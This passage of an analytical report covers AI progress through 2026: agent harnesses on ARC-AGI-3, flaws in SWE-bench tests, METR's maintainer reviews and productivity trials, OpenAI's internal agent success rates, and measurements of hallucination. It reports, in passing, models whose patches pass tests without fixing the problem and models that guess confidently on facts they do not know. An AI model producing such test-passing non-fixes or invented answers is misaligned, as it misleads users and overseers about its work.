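Two earlier works gave researchers ways to measure and name such gains. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated how much extra training compute would produce the same improvement as a given technique. On the relevant benchmark, most of the techniques they surveyed matched the gain from increasing training compute more than fivefold, and some matched the gain from increasing it more than twentyfold. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called such gains "unhobbling" in *Situational Awareness* (2024), because they remove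 obstacles to using abilities that a model already has. Both works include some techniques that require further training, so their categories are broader than better use of existing capability.

#### Tools

Running code helps a great deal in ARC-AGI-3 because it lets an agent build a small simulation of the game and test plans without using any actions. Sergey Rodionov's baseline1 does this, and scored 99.0% on the public games for $400. Astra did something similar when ARC Prize gave it a place to run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find paths, another for combat and a third to predict patrols, then checked the predictions against what it observed.

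Access to tools isn't enough, however. ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent harness, and let it use memory and run code. It scored 5.2% in May 2026 at a cost of $2,912. Entries on the community leaderboard use different models, and most developers report their own scores, so the gap between OpenClaw and baseline1 shows what is possible but doesn't measure how much a harness adds.

#### Repeated attempts with selection

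Repeated attempts help only if the system can recognise a right answer among the wrong ones. The static ARC-AGI puzzles make this easy, since a correct program must reproduce all the example pairs. In June 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had a model write and refine thousands of programs per puzzle, and scored 43% on ARC-AGI-1.

Giving a model more attempts at a problem soon brings smaller gains. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports o3's scores with six samples per puzzle and with 1,024, which took 172 times as much compute. The larger run raised the score from about 75% to 88% and roughly halved the failures. Eleven months later, Gemini 3 Pro reached 75% for 49 cents a puzzle.

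#### Checking

Ryan Brown's Retrodict records every frame of an ARC-AGI-3 game. Before the agent can act on a theory of the rules, the theory must correctly reproduce everything that has happened so far. Retrodict scored 99.9% on the public games for $654. Its design limits errors in which an agent misunderstands a game early on and then wastes many actions on a plan that cannot work.

NVIDIA's harness for finding security flaws uses a stricter form of checking. Ordinary code, rather than the model, checks whether a program crashed, whether the crash matches the reported flaw and whether it happens again. The harness solved 86.8% of the tasks on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, but NVIDIA doesn't say how much of that came from the checks.

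#### Context management

OpenAI's experiment with Sol gives the clearest measurement of any of these mechanisms, because it changed only how the harness handled the model's history. NVIDIA also tested a memory that the agent searches and corrects as it works. With GPT-5.5, the agent scored 11.8 points higher using this memory than it did keeping notes in files. That implies it scored about 38% with ordinary notes, so most of its advantage over the standard harness didn't depend on the memory.

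Better memory can also save money without raising scores. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, cites research in which a harness kept its history in a separate log and retrieved only the relevant parts. Two specialised harnesses with similar scores used 4.2 to 5.8 times as many tokens.

#### Parallel agents

The ARC-AGI-3 results offer little support for using several agents at once. NVIDIA researchers first built DreamTeam, a system of six agents with fixed roles and a shared workspace, which scored 38.1% and cost $18,000. They then reduced the design to one agent with 45 lines of instructions. With GPT-5.5, that agent scored 50.2% for less than $20 a game, or under $500 for the whole set. DreamTeam may have used a weaker model, so its lower score may not be due to coordination between agents. Tycho, which can pass work to a second agent, completed all the public games,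 but it cost more than four times as much as Retrodict, a single agent that scored 99.9%.

#### More inference compute

In Astra's table, going from low to maximum reasoning effort on the standard harness added 45 points and reduced the total cost from $38,166 to $26,098, perhaps because better decisions finished the games in fewer turns. With the Provider Adapter, the same change added only 0.6 points. Extra reasoning could make up for only some of the missing memory, because Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than it did at maximum effort on the standard harness.

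### Do new models absorb what harnesses add?

*ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best and most general ideas from harnesses will end up in the models, and gives chain of thought as a precedent. Writing out intermediate steps began as a way of prompting existing models, and OpenAI later trained o1 to do it without being asked. Models also quickly overtook the harness records on ARC-AGI-2, which supports the prediction. They now score up to 95.8% on that test in ARC Prize's official runs, which provide no harness or tools.

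Two things weaken this evidence. A developer can run its own tools behind the interface customers use, and ARC Prize can't see whether it does, so a harness may have contributed to a result attributed to the model alone. ARC Prize also believes that developers have trained models on very large numbers of similar puzzles, on purpose or by accident. Gemini 3 once used the number code for colours from ARC's puzzles in its reasoning, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the code. Training on similar puzzles would raise a model's score without teaching it the search and checking that the older harnesses supplied.

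On ARC-AGI-3, specialised harnesses lost their lead within weeks. In July 2026, Tycho reached 100% on the public games. In early September, Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private games using only general memory features, without code execution or a strategy written for the games. Astra still needed those memory features, but it made the specialised part of the harness unnecessary.

By late November, ARC Prize listed scores above 97% for flagship models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Its table doesn't include the harness used for each score, and its figure for September's Astra is the Provider Adapter result, so readers can't tell from it whether newer models still need help with memory.

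### Do harnesses pay only once a model is capable enough?

A better harness can greatly improve a weaker model's score, though the two-model comparison gives some support to the claim that weaker models benefit less. NOOA added about 50 points to GPT-5.5 and 77 to the stronger Sol. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.4% on the standard harness, but that didn't mean it couldn't benefit from a better one.

Results on individual games vary much more. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a version of one game with the standard harness and 97.1% with a harness from researchers at Duke University. On another game it scored 0% with both. The researchers had built and tuned general harnesses on three public games, and ARC Prize then tested those harnesses on unseen games. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that the improvement on familiar games doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. A threshold may therefore exist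 for each kind of problem, so a model's overall score is a poor guide to whether a harness will help.

A cheaper, weaker model can also score higher with notes from a stronger one. Agno, another maker of agent software, gave Gemini 3.7 Flash notes that GPT-5.6 had written while playing. Flash's score rose from 37% to 96%, and it used a third as many output tokens. The notes probably covered the same games, in which case they contained many of the discoveries that the test is meant to require. Such notes would help a business that repeats the same kind of task many times, but they would make the score nearly worthless as a measure of Flash's ability to learn something new.

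In NVIDIA's most dramatic result, its AVO system completed all 183 public levels with Opus 5. AVO adds persistent memory and a supervisor that redirects the agent when it gets stuck. NVIDIA contrasts this result with the model's official score of about 30%, but warns that the two runs used different settings and that the comparison can't be used to measure AVO's contribution. The runs also used different games.

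### Can tools explain the recent gains in coding?

Marcus credits much of the recent progress to tools and harnesses, and calls it a vindication of neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and programs. Tools and harnesses can have an effect that large. On ARC-AGI-3, running code and keeping notes raised GPT-5.5's score from almost nothing to around 40% or 50%.

Better tools can explain progress from one model to the next, however, only if the tools improved between models. METR's agents could already run code in early 2025, and their time horizons kept rising as METR tested newer models. In February 2026, METR compared its own fairly simple harnesses with two commercial ones, Claude Code (with Opus 4.5) and Codex (with GPT-5). Neither commercial harness gave a significantly longer time horizon. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that better harnesses produced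 most of the growth METR had measured up to then.

NVIDIA's coding results suggest a similar conclusion. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, GPT-5.5 scored 82.2% with NVIDIA's NOOA harness and 78.2% and 78.6% with two others. Once an agent can read files, edit them and run tests, a better harness seems to add only a few points on bugs of this size. It can make a larger difference to cost, since one of the other harnesses used twice as many tokens as NOOA. However, NVIDIA reported these figures for its own product, and a harness may help less with short bug fixes than with a project lasting several days.

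Marcus's claim is stronger if it includes training, since reinforcement learning for coding also relies on interpreters and tests. But a model trained this way keeps what it learned when a user moves it to a different harness, so the gain is in the model even if larger-scale pretraining did not produce it.

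## Long coding tasks and large codebases, in tests and in real projects

An agent that fixes small bugs well can fail on a large project, where much of the difficulty comes from the surrounding code. Scores on coding tests have risen quickly, and programmers now give agents jobs that would take a person hours or days. Evidence from real projects also shows improvement, but agents succeed there much less often than their test scores suggest.

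### What a large codebase demands

A codebase is all of a program's source code, along with its tests, settings and documentation. One obstacle for a model is the limited size of its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. A line of code takes roughly ten tokens, so a million-token window holds about 100,000 lines, and many commercial products have millions of lines. A larger window would help, but most of the work would remain.

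Suppose an online shop asks an agent to let customers pay in a second currency. The agent first has to find the code that handles prices. A search for "price" may return thousands of matches and still miss an important file that uses "amount" instead.

Next, the agent has to work out what else depends on that code. Invoices, refunds and tax reports may all use the same function and rely on it returning dollars. Some dependencies are hard to see, such as a nightly program that reads prices straight from the database.

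The agent also has to follow conventions that nobody wrote down. For example, the shop's programmers may store all amounts of money as whole cents because a rounding error once caused trouble. An agent that stores fractions of a euro instead could write code that works today but that no colleague would accept.

Finally, a change can break a distant part of the codebase. The new payment page may work perfectly while the month-end refund report now adds euros to dollars. If no test covers that report, the agent gets no error message and the mistake stays in the code.

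Search tools, written guidelines and thorough tests help with these problems without any change to the model. A better model also helps, because it is more likely to look in the right places and to detect changes that don't fit the existing code.

Some difficulties lie outside the code. Lee points out that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks and involve other people. The goal may change along the way, and colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good.

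### Why OpenAI gave up on two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified was for a long time the standard test of coding agents. It contains 500 issues (bug reports and requests for changes) from 12 open-source projects. The agent receives an issue and the project's code, then writes a patch (a set of edits) to resolve the issue. An automated tester then checks whether the patched code passes the issue's tests, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The agent has to find its way around a real codebase, but the changes are usually small. In a sample of 95 issues, the original human fixes changed about 17 lines on average.

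SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark from the data company Scale AI, uses the same approach but requires larger code changes. OpenAI withdrew its support for both benchmarks in 2026.

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February, concentrating on 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of those problems had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or a sixth of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems.

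Faulty tests lower scores, and memorised solutions raise them. If the 82 problems were impossible without inside knowledge, an agent without it could score at most about 84%. GPT-5.5 had already scored 82.2% with NVIDIA's harness, so the differences between harnesses on this benchmark may be small partly because there was little room left to improve.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* traces the faults to how people build such benchmarks. Programmers wrote the original issues and patches for one another, often during long discussions, so the description, the accepted code and the tests don't always match. For example, the programmers might agree to call a new option "strict" without adding the name to the issue. An agent that calls the option "exact" would then fail the tests even if its code works.

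### Would the maintainers accept the patches?

Tests can also be too lenient. They check what a program does in certain cases, but its maintainers care about much more than that. METR checked this directly in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change that maintainers merge if they accept it.) METR asked four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written patches without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one.

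The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as full marks, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, their approval rate was 24 percentage points below the models' test scores. Some rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards.

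| Model | Issues passed, out of 95 | Main change in the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | many more approvals, but also more patches that passed the tests without fixing the problem |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | few extra approvals, but many failures were now only about code quality |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | better code quality |
| GPT-5 | 61 | much weaker code quality than Anthropic's models |

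Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on three more issues than Opus 4, a gain small enough to look like a plateau, but the maintainers noticed that its code was cleaner. A test can therefore exaggerate how useful an agent is and still miss some of its improvement.

METR could not establish whether the gap between test scores and maintainer approval was growing. Approval appeared to rise about ten points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level. It shrank to about four points a year when METR included only models that were state of the art at release, and in one of the three projects approval appeared to rise faster than test scores.

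The study also put the agents at a disadvantage by giving each a single attempt, whereas human contributors usually get comments and revise their work. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the remaining problems with style and project standards. That is plausible, since an agent can't follow a convention it has no way to discover. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so later ones may do better.

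One of METR's findings seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit because the two examined different things. OpenAI took the problems that models found hardest and asked whether the tests could reject a correct solution. METR had maintainers review a few agent-written patches that had failed the tests. Many of these patches were simply wrong, and the tests had rejected an acceptable patch in only one of 27 issues.

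### How realistic are METR's longer tasks?

A 17-line fix is a poor test of whether a model can do a job that takes days. METR's time horizon measure covers longer work, but its tasks are artificial, as Witkin points out.

Much of his evidence comes from METR's own paper. Software scored every task, which left less room for open-ended work and judgment. The tasks involved no other agents, rarely required care with a limited resource and seldom penalized a single mistake. Their environments mostly stayed the same unless the agent changed them, whereas in a large codebase colleagues may rewrite a file while the agent is working on it.

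METR rated its longer tasks on 16 such factors to produce a "messiness" score. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result. He is right that the figure deserved more attention. But the strongest model in that paper was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, so the figure is a poor guide to what agents can do now. A low success rate also doesn't show that progress on messy tasks is slow.

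Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the tasks. He identified 35 of the 46 task groups that METR had taken from its main collection. Eleven contained tasks with published solutions, and in another ten the tasks were public. If models had memorised answers, the horizons would be too long, but he doesn't show that any model had.

Witkin's remaining complaint is about the human times. METR had about three successful attempts per task, mostly by people from its own professional network, and paid them by the hour, which he argues rewarded slow work. But the fastest person on a task also received a bonus of the hourly rate multiplied by the average time, which discouraged slow work except among people who had no chance of being fastest. On a task that took four hours on average, at $100 an hour, someone who took an extra hour earned another $100 but could lose a $400 bonus.

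*How to game the METR plot* raises a different worry, that a developer could lengthen its model's horizon by training on security contests and machine-learning engineering. Only 14 of METR's tasks took people between about 1.5 and 3.5 hours, and most of those are of these two kinds. OpenAI has openly targeted such skills, which are useful in themselves, but a gain achieved this way might not carry over to an unfamiliar codebase.

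METR (2026) agrees that its horizons do not automatically apply to other work. It reports similar horizons for maths, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. In *Where is my ten minute AGI*, Epoch AI asks why systems with a horizon of about an hour had not automated more everyday work, given that most emails take less than an hour to write. People may underuse AI, but Epoch thinks limits on what the systems can do matter more.

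According to Newsroom America, Sayash Kapoor of AI as Normal Technology welcomed METR's newer, more open-ended tasks and was not surprised that models still did badly on them.

### Agents at work inside OpenAI

Developers can avoid artificial tasks by recording what happens when their own staff use agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often agents completed researchers' requests on their own, grouping the requests by how long they would have taken a person.

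| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones. It was 35% on tasks twice as long, compared with the 21% or so expected if the risk of failure per unit of length were constant. The mix of easy and hard requests could explain this smaller drop, as it could in METR's tests.

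Success depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, 35% when launching them, and 25% when working on code that runs models and serves them to users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (iXBT, 2026) also reports success rates of 72% for technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models.

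Broader categories show the same pattern. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure between August and October. The weakest category includes much of the work of fitting new code into a large existing system. OpenAI's researchers also found that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take a person a long time to correct.

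OpenAI warns that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). As an extreme example, suppose researchers at first gave agents only inference code, with a success rate of 25%, and later made monitoring 40% of the tasks. Overall success would rise to about 47% even if the agents had not improved at anything.

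In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which has the same main title as the November report, described how researchers' use of agents had changed since January. Technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work at which agents later did best, had grown especially quickly. But researchers were also delegating longer and more complex tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate. These changes in the mix of tasks could therefore have made agents' progress look either faster or slower than it was.

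OpenAI's measure of success adds more uncertainty. In the September report, an AI system judged whether each task had succeeded and how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which may include much of the work that is hard to check. Tasks could also count as successful if people had helped. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

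### Naam's gap between tests and work

Naam used these figures in *The Real World vs the Graphs* in November 2026 to argue against popular charts of AI progress. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Google had published its data for a single period when it released Gemini 4 Argon.

Naam compares these with estimates, based on ECI scores, of the task lengths the same class of models would achieve on METR's tests. The estimated lengths are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's. The original *AI 2027* scenario implied tasks more than 100 times as long.

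Naam raised OpenAI's figure to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in agents' tools. We can roughly estimate how much such an adjustment could matter by taking OpenAI's two success rates for each month, assigning them to tasks of about 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes, and extrapolating from them with the type of curve METR uses.

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
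|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 51 minutes | about 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

This gives an October figure of 16 minutes before any adjustment. The figure would be 26 minutes if 10% of the requests were impossible, and 44 minutes if 20% were. Naam's test-based estimate is nearly nine hours. Impossible requests could change the October figure severalfold, but they can't plausibly explain the whole gap, because more than half of the four-to-eight-hour requests would have had to be impossible.

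The calculation uses only two points for each month, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range those points cover. It still suggests that measured growth depends heavily on the success rate used. Between March and October, the task length at 50% success grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, which is close to the pace in METR's tests. The length at 80% success grew by only about 30%. Naam's claim that progress at work lags far behind the forecasts is about 80% success, and it looks much weaker at 50%.

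Differences in how long the tasks are assumed to take humans could explain much of the gap in level. Naam acknowledges that METR's times are those of generally skilled programmers, and that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows its code, a job that counts as ten hours in METR's tests could count as one hour at OpenAI. Correcting for a tenfold difference would reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. Some of the gap also comes from using the ECI to predict horizons that METR hasn't measured. The longest 80% horizon on METR's chart, for Mythos, is about four hours, or 15 times OpenAI's figure.

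What remains still matters to anyone who uses the charts to predict when agents will take over whole projects. Naam's figures also have the great advantage of describing work people needed done. He could not include Anthropic, which he criticises for publishing less detailed data than OpenAI.

A month earlier, Todd (2026) had reached a very different judgment in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI researchers and he himself had expected too little, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Both writers could be right if test results exceeded most forecasts while everyday work lagged behind the tests.

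### Do agents make programmers faster?

An agent can be useful without completing a task alone, because a programmer can guide it, correct it and combine its work with their own. METR ran randomised trials to measure how using AI affected experienced open-source developers working on projects they already knew. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

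In the first trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The best models at the time could already pass 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified, so many people had expected AI to save time. METR thinks its later finding about maintainers makes the result slightly less surprising. If half of the patches that pass the tests still need work, someone has to spend time identifying them.

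METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took an estimated 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

Both results are consistent with AI having no effect, and METR considers both unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. The trial therefore left out many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which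 probably made the problem worse.

Developers often did something else while an agent ran, which also made it hard for them to say how long the agent's task had taken. METR believes AI was probably saving developers more time by early 2026 than a year earlier, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much more.

The change from a slowdown to a probable speed-up also has several possible causes. Between the two trials, the models improved, agents such as Claude Code and Codex came into wide use, and the developers gained experience with them. Because METR randomised only whether developers could use AI, the trials can't show which of these mattered most.

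Epoch AI analysed 7,524 pull requests that OpenAI merged into its public Codex repository between April 2025 and June 2026. Three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor's merged work would have taken such an engineer more than 24 hours without AI, by these estimates.

These changes went into a real product, so they had to satisfy its maintainers. But the estimate rises with the amount of code, so it may overstate the work in a change if an agent writes 500 lines where a careful engineer would write 100. The contributors were also building their own company's coding agent, and were probably unusually good at using one.

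### How much of the progress comes from better models?

METR's study of patches provides the cleanest evidence that the models themselves improved, because all five models used the same harness. Across about a year of releases, the number of issues passed rose from 30 to 63 out of 95, and the newer Claude models also wrote code that maintainers liked better.

This is not clear evidence of a jump in raw capability. Post-training may have taught the models to write tidier code and follow a project's conventions without making them better at harder self-contained problems. Some of the newer models may also have trained on the benchmark's issues, though that would not easily explain why blinded reviewers preferred their code.

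Better use clearly contributes too. Before August, researchers at OpenAI had to step in during most of the long tasks that agents completed, so people and agents together finished work that the agents would often have failed to finish alone. The median researcher's daily use of computing power also rose, from a little over $600 at list prices in mid-August to $2,400 in October. Much of the increase may have gone to running more agents at once, which lets a researcher finish more tasks without making any one agent more likely to succeed.

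OpenAI's rising success rates can't be divided between these causes, because from March to October the company changed its models, its tools and the tasks it gave them, and its staff had seven more months of practice. However, in a survey reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather have the latest internal model than a 2024 model plus a mid-career human engineer. Practice and better tools alone are unlikely to explain such a one-sided answer, although the researchers were judging their own company's product.

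Better models probably produced most of the measured improvement in coding, mainly by becoming more reliable at skills they already partly had. Better use then determined how much of that improvement reached real projects. Both could raise the low success rates on inference code. A written guide to the system might prevent some failures, while others probably require a model that can work out how an unfamiliar system fits together.

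## Whether hallucination falls and reliability rises as models become more capable

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system succeeds across repeated runs and changed conditions. The best recent models give false answers to fewer factual questions than those of 2025, but some still guess at most of the questions they can't answer. In the most detailed study of reliability, it rose much more slowly than accuracy.

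### Why pretraining produces false statements

Even a model trained only on true statements would produce false ones, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They start from an easier job than writing true statements, which is telling true statements from false ones. Imagine a test that mixes true statements with an equal number of random false ones. It labels a statement true if the model gives it a high enough probability. The share of the model's own statements that are false is then at least:

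false share ≥ 2 × m − V/E − δ

Here m is the share of statements the test labels wrongly, V/E is the ratio of valid answers to wrong ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the training text. The last two terms are usually small, since a question such as someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, and pretraining pushes δ towards zero. So if the test mislabels 10% of the statements, at least about 20% of what the model writes will be false.

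Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work one out from other facts. It needs to have seen the date, preferably many times. Kalai and colleagues show that a model's error rate on such facts is roughly at least the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed.

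Other falsehoods come from a weakness in the model, and better models stop producing them. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model reads text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters hard. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells the word out first and reliably gets 1. More reasoning would not help a model give the birthday of someone who never appeared in its training data.

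*Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier framework behind the birthday result has no measure of truth beyond the source text. A model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement missing from Wikipedia, even a true one. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors directly, but it assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text contains many, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher than their theoretical minimum.

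Hallucination is still avoidable despite this result. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The minimum applies to models straight out of pretraining, and later training can teach a model to decline to answer.

### Why grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations survive post-training largely because of how developers score their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model faces 100 questions and has a 10% chance of getting each one right. If it guesses every time, it can expect to score 10 points and make 90 false statements, whereas declining every time would avoid false statements but score zero.

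A penalty for wrong answers changes the best policy. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deducting t / (1 − t) points for each mistake. A model with probability p of being right can then expect this many points from answering:

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

The result is positive only when p is greater than t, so a model maximises its score by following the instruction. With a one-point penalty, guessing on the 100 questions would earn 10 points and lose 90. The table shows the expected points per question for three levels of confidence.

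| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (t = 50%) | Penalty of 3 (t = 75%) | Penalty of 9 (t = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(The paper itself prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for declining to answer. They therefore argue that adding a few specialised tests would do little to reduce hallucination as long as the benchmarks developers care about most still reward guessing.

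The paper explains an incentive but doesn't measure how much it matters. Developers choose their own post-training rewards and needn't copy public benchmarks. But some evidence suggests that post-training can make a model's confidence less trustworthy. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's stated probabilities matched its success rate closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

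### Three numbers that people confuse

A model's reported "hallucination rate" can refer to different numbers. One is the share of all questions the model answers correctly, and another is the share it answers falsely. A third is the share of false answers among only the questions it didn't get right, where it could have declined to answer. These invented results for 100 questions show how the third can get worse while the other two improve.

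| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 40 | 80 |
| False answers | 30 | 14 |
| Declined | 30 | 6 |
| Share of all questions answered falsely | 30% | 14% |
| Share of unknown questions answered falsely | 50% | 70% |

The newer model makes less than half as many false statements as the older one, but it is more likely to invent an answer when it lacks the correct one.

Conversely, two models with equal knowledge can make very different numbers of false statements. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave acceptable descriptions 38.8% of the time. But Llama hallucinated on 30% of all questions and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined to answer about 31% and Gemma under 3%. However, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions, which would make them frustrating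 to use.

Even a refusal may contain false statements. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about things that don't exist, so they should decline to answer. In a manual review of 64 refusals, 23 went on to make specific claims about related topics, and 11 of those (17% of all the refusals) contained something false or invented. The sample is small, but a benchmark that counts every refusal as harmless will miss such errors.

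### How often the models of 2026 answer falsely

Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis (2025) describe AA-Omniscience, a broad test that measures the three numbers separately. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Each needs a short, exact answer, such as a name or a date. The models have no search tools or reference material, and the instructions say that declining is better than giving a wrong answer. The test deducts one point for each false answer and reports the net score per 100 questions.

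The table combines the paper's results with Artificial Analysis' April 2026 figures, its September ranking and *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which launched in October. Where Artificial Analysis gave only two of the numbers, the others are calculated from them.

| Model | Results from | Right | False | Unknown questions answered falsely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 26% |
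| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 49% |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 11% |

GPT-5.5 got far more questions right than GPT-5 and gave fewer false answers, but it guessed wrongly on a larger share of the questions it couldn't answer. A reader who looked only at the last column would think OpenAI's models had become less truthful.

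OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, also improved on that number. In September it had a net score of 44 and got at most 65% of the questions right, so it gave false answers to at most 21% of all questions and at most 60% of those it didn't get right.

Google's models changed the most. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro had a net score of 13 in November 2025 and was 14 points more accurate than the next best model. Those figures imply that it gave false answers to roughly 85% of the questions it didn't know. A year later the rate was 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Carbon answered only slightly more questions correctly than Gemini 3 Pro had, so most of the improvement came from declining to answer more often. The October version of the benchmark dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models'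 scores, but that change can't plausibly explain such a large fall in the rate of false answers.

Which model is better depends on how much harm a false answer does. Fable 5.1 got about nine more questions per hundred right than Carbon, but gave about 17 more false answers. Fable is better if a false answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, and Carbon is better otherwise. With Kalai and colleagues' penalty of nine points per false answer, Fable would score −130 and Carbon about +17.

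A low figure in the last column doesn't by itself indicate a good model. The lowest in September was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that probably declined almost every question. A model that declined every question would have scored zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested in 2025.

The figures also overstate how often most users encounter hallucinations. Artificial Analysis chose questions that leading models found difficult, and people rarely ask a chatbot for such obscure facts without letting it search. Search makes better use of existing capability, and it helps directly with questions about someone's birthday because the model no longer has to remember the date. The model still has an incentive to guess when a search finds nothing, though, and Jackson and colleagues note that it needs some knowledge of a field to search it well.

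Memorised answers are a smaller worry. Artificial Analysis kept some of the questions private, and across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

### How Princeton measured reliability

An agent that takes actions can fail in more ways than a model that answers questions. It might cancel the right booking today and the wrong one tomorrow, or fail because a customer phrased a request differently. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tried to measure such problems separately from the average success rate. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest dated from early 2024, and the newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

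The researchers tested the agents on two benchmarks. GAIA tests general assistants on tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps, and the researchers used 165 of them. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24. They borrowed four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

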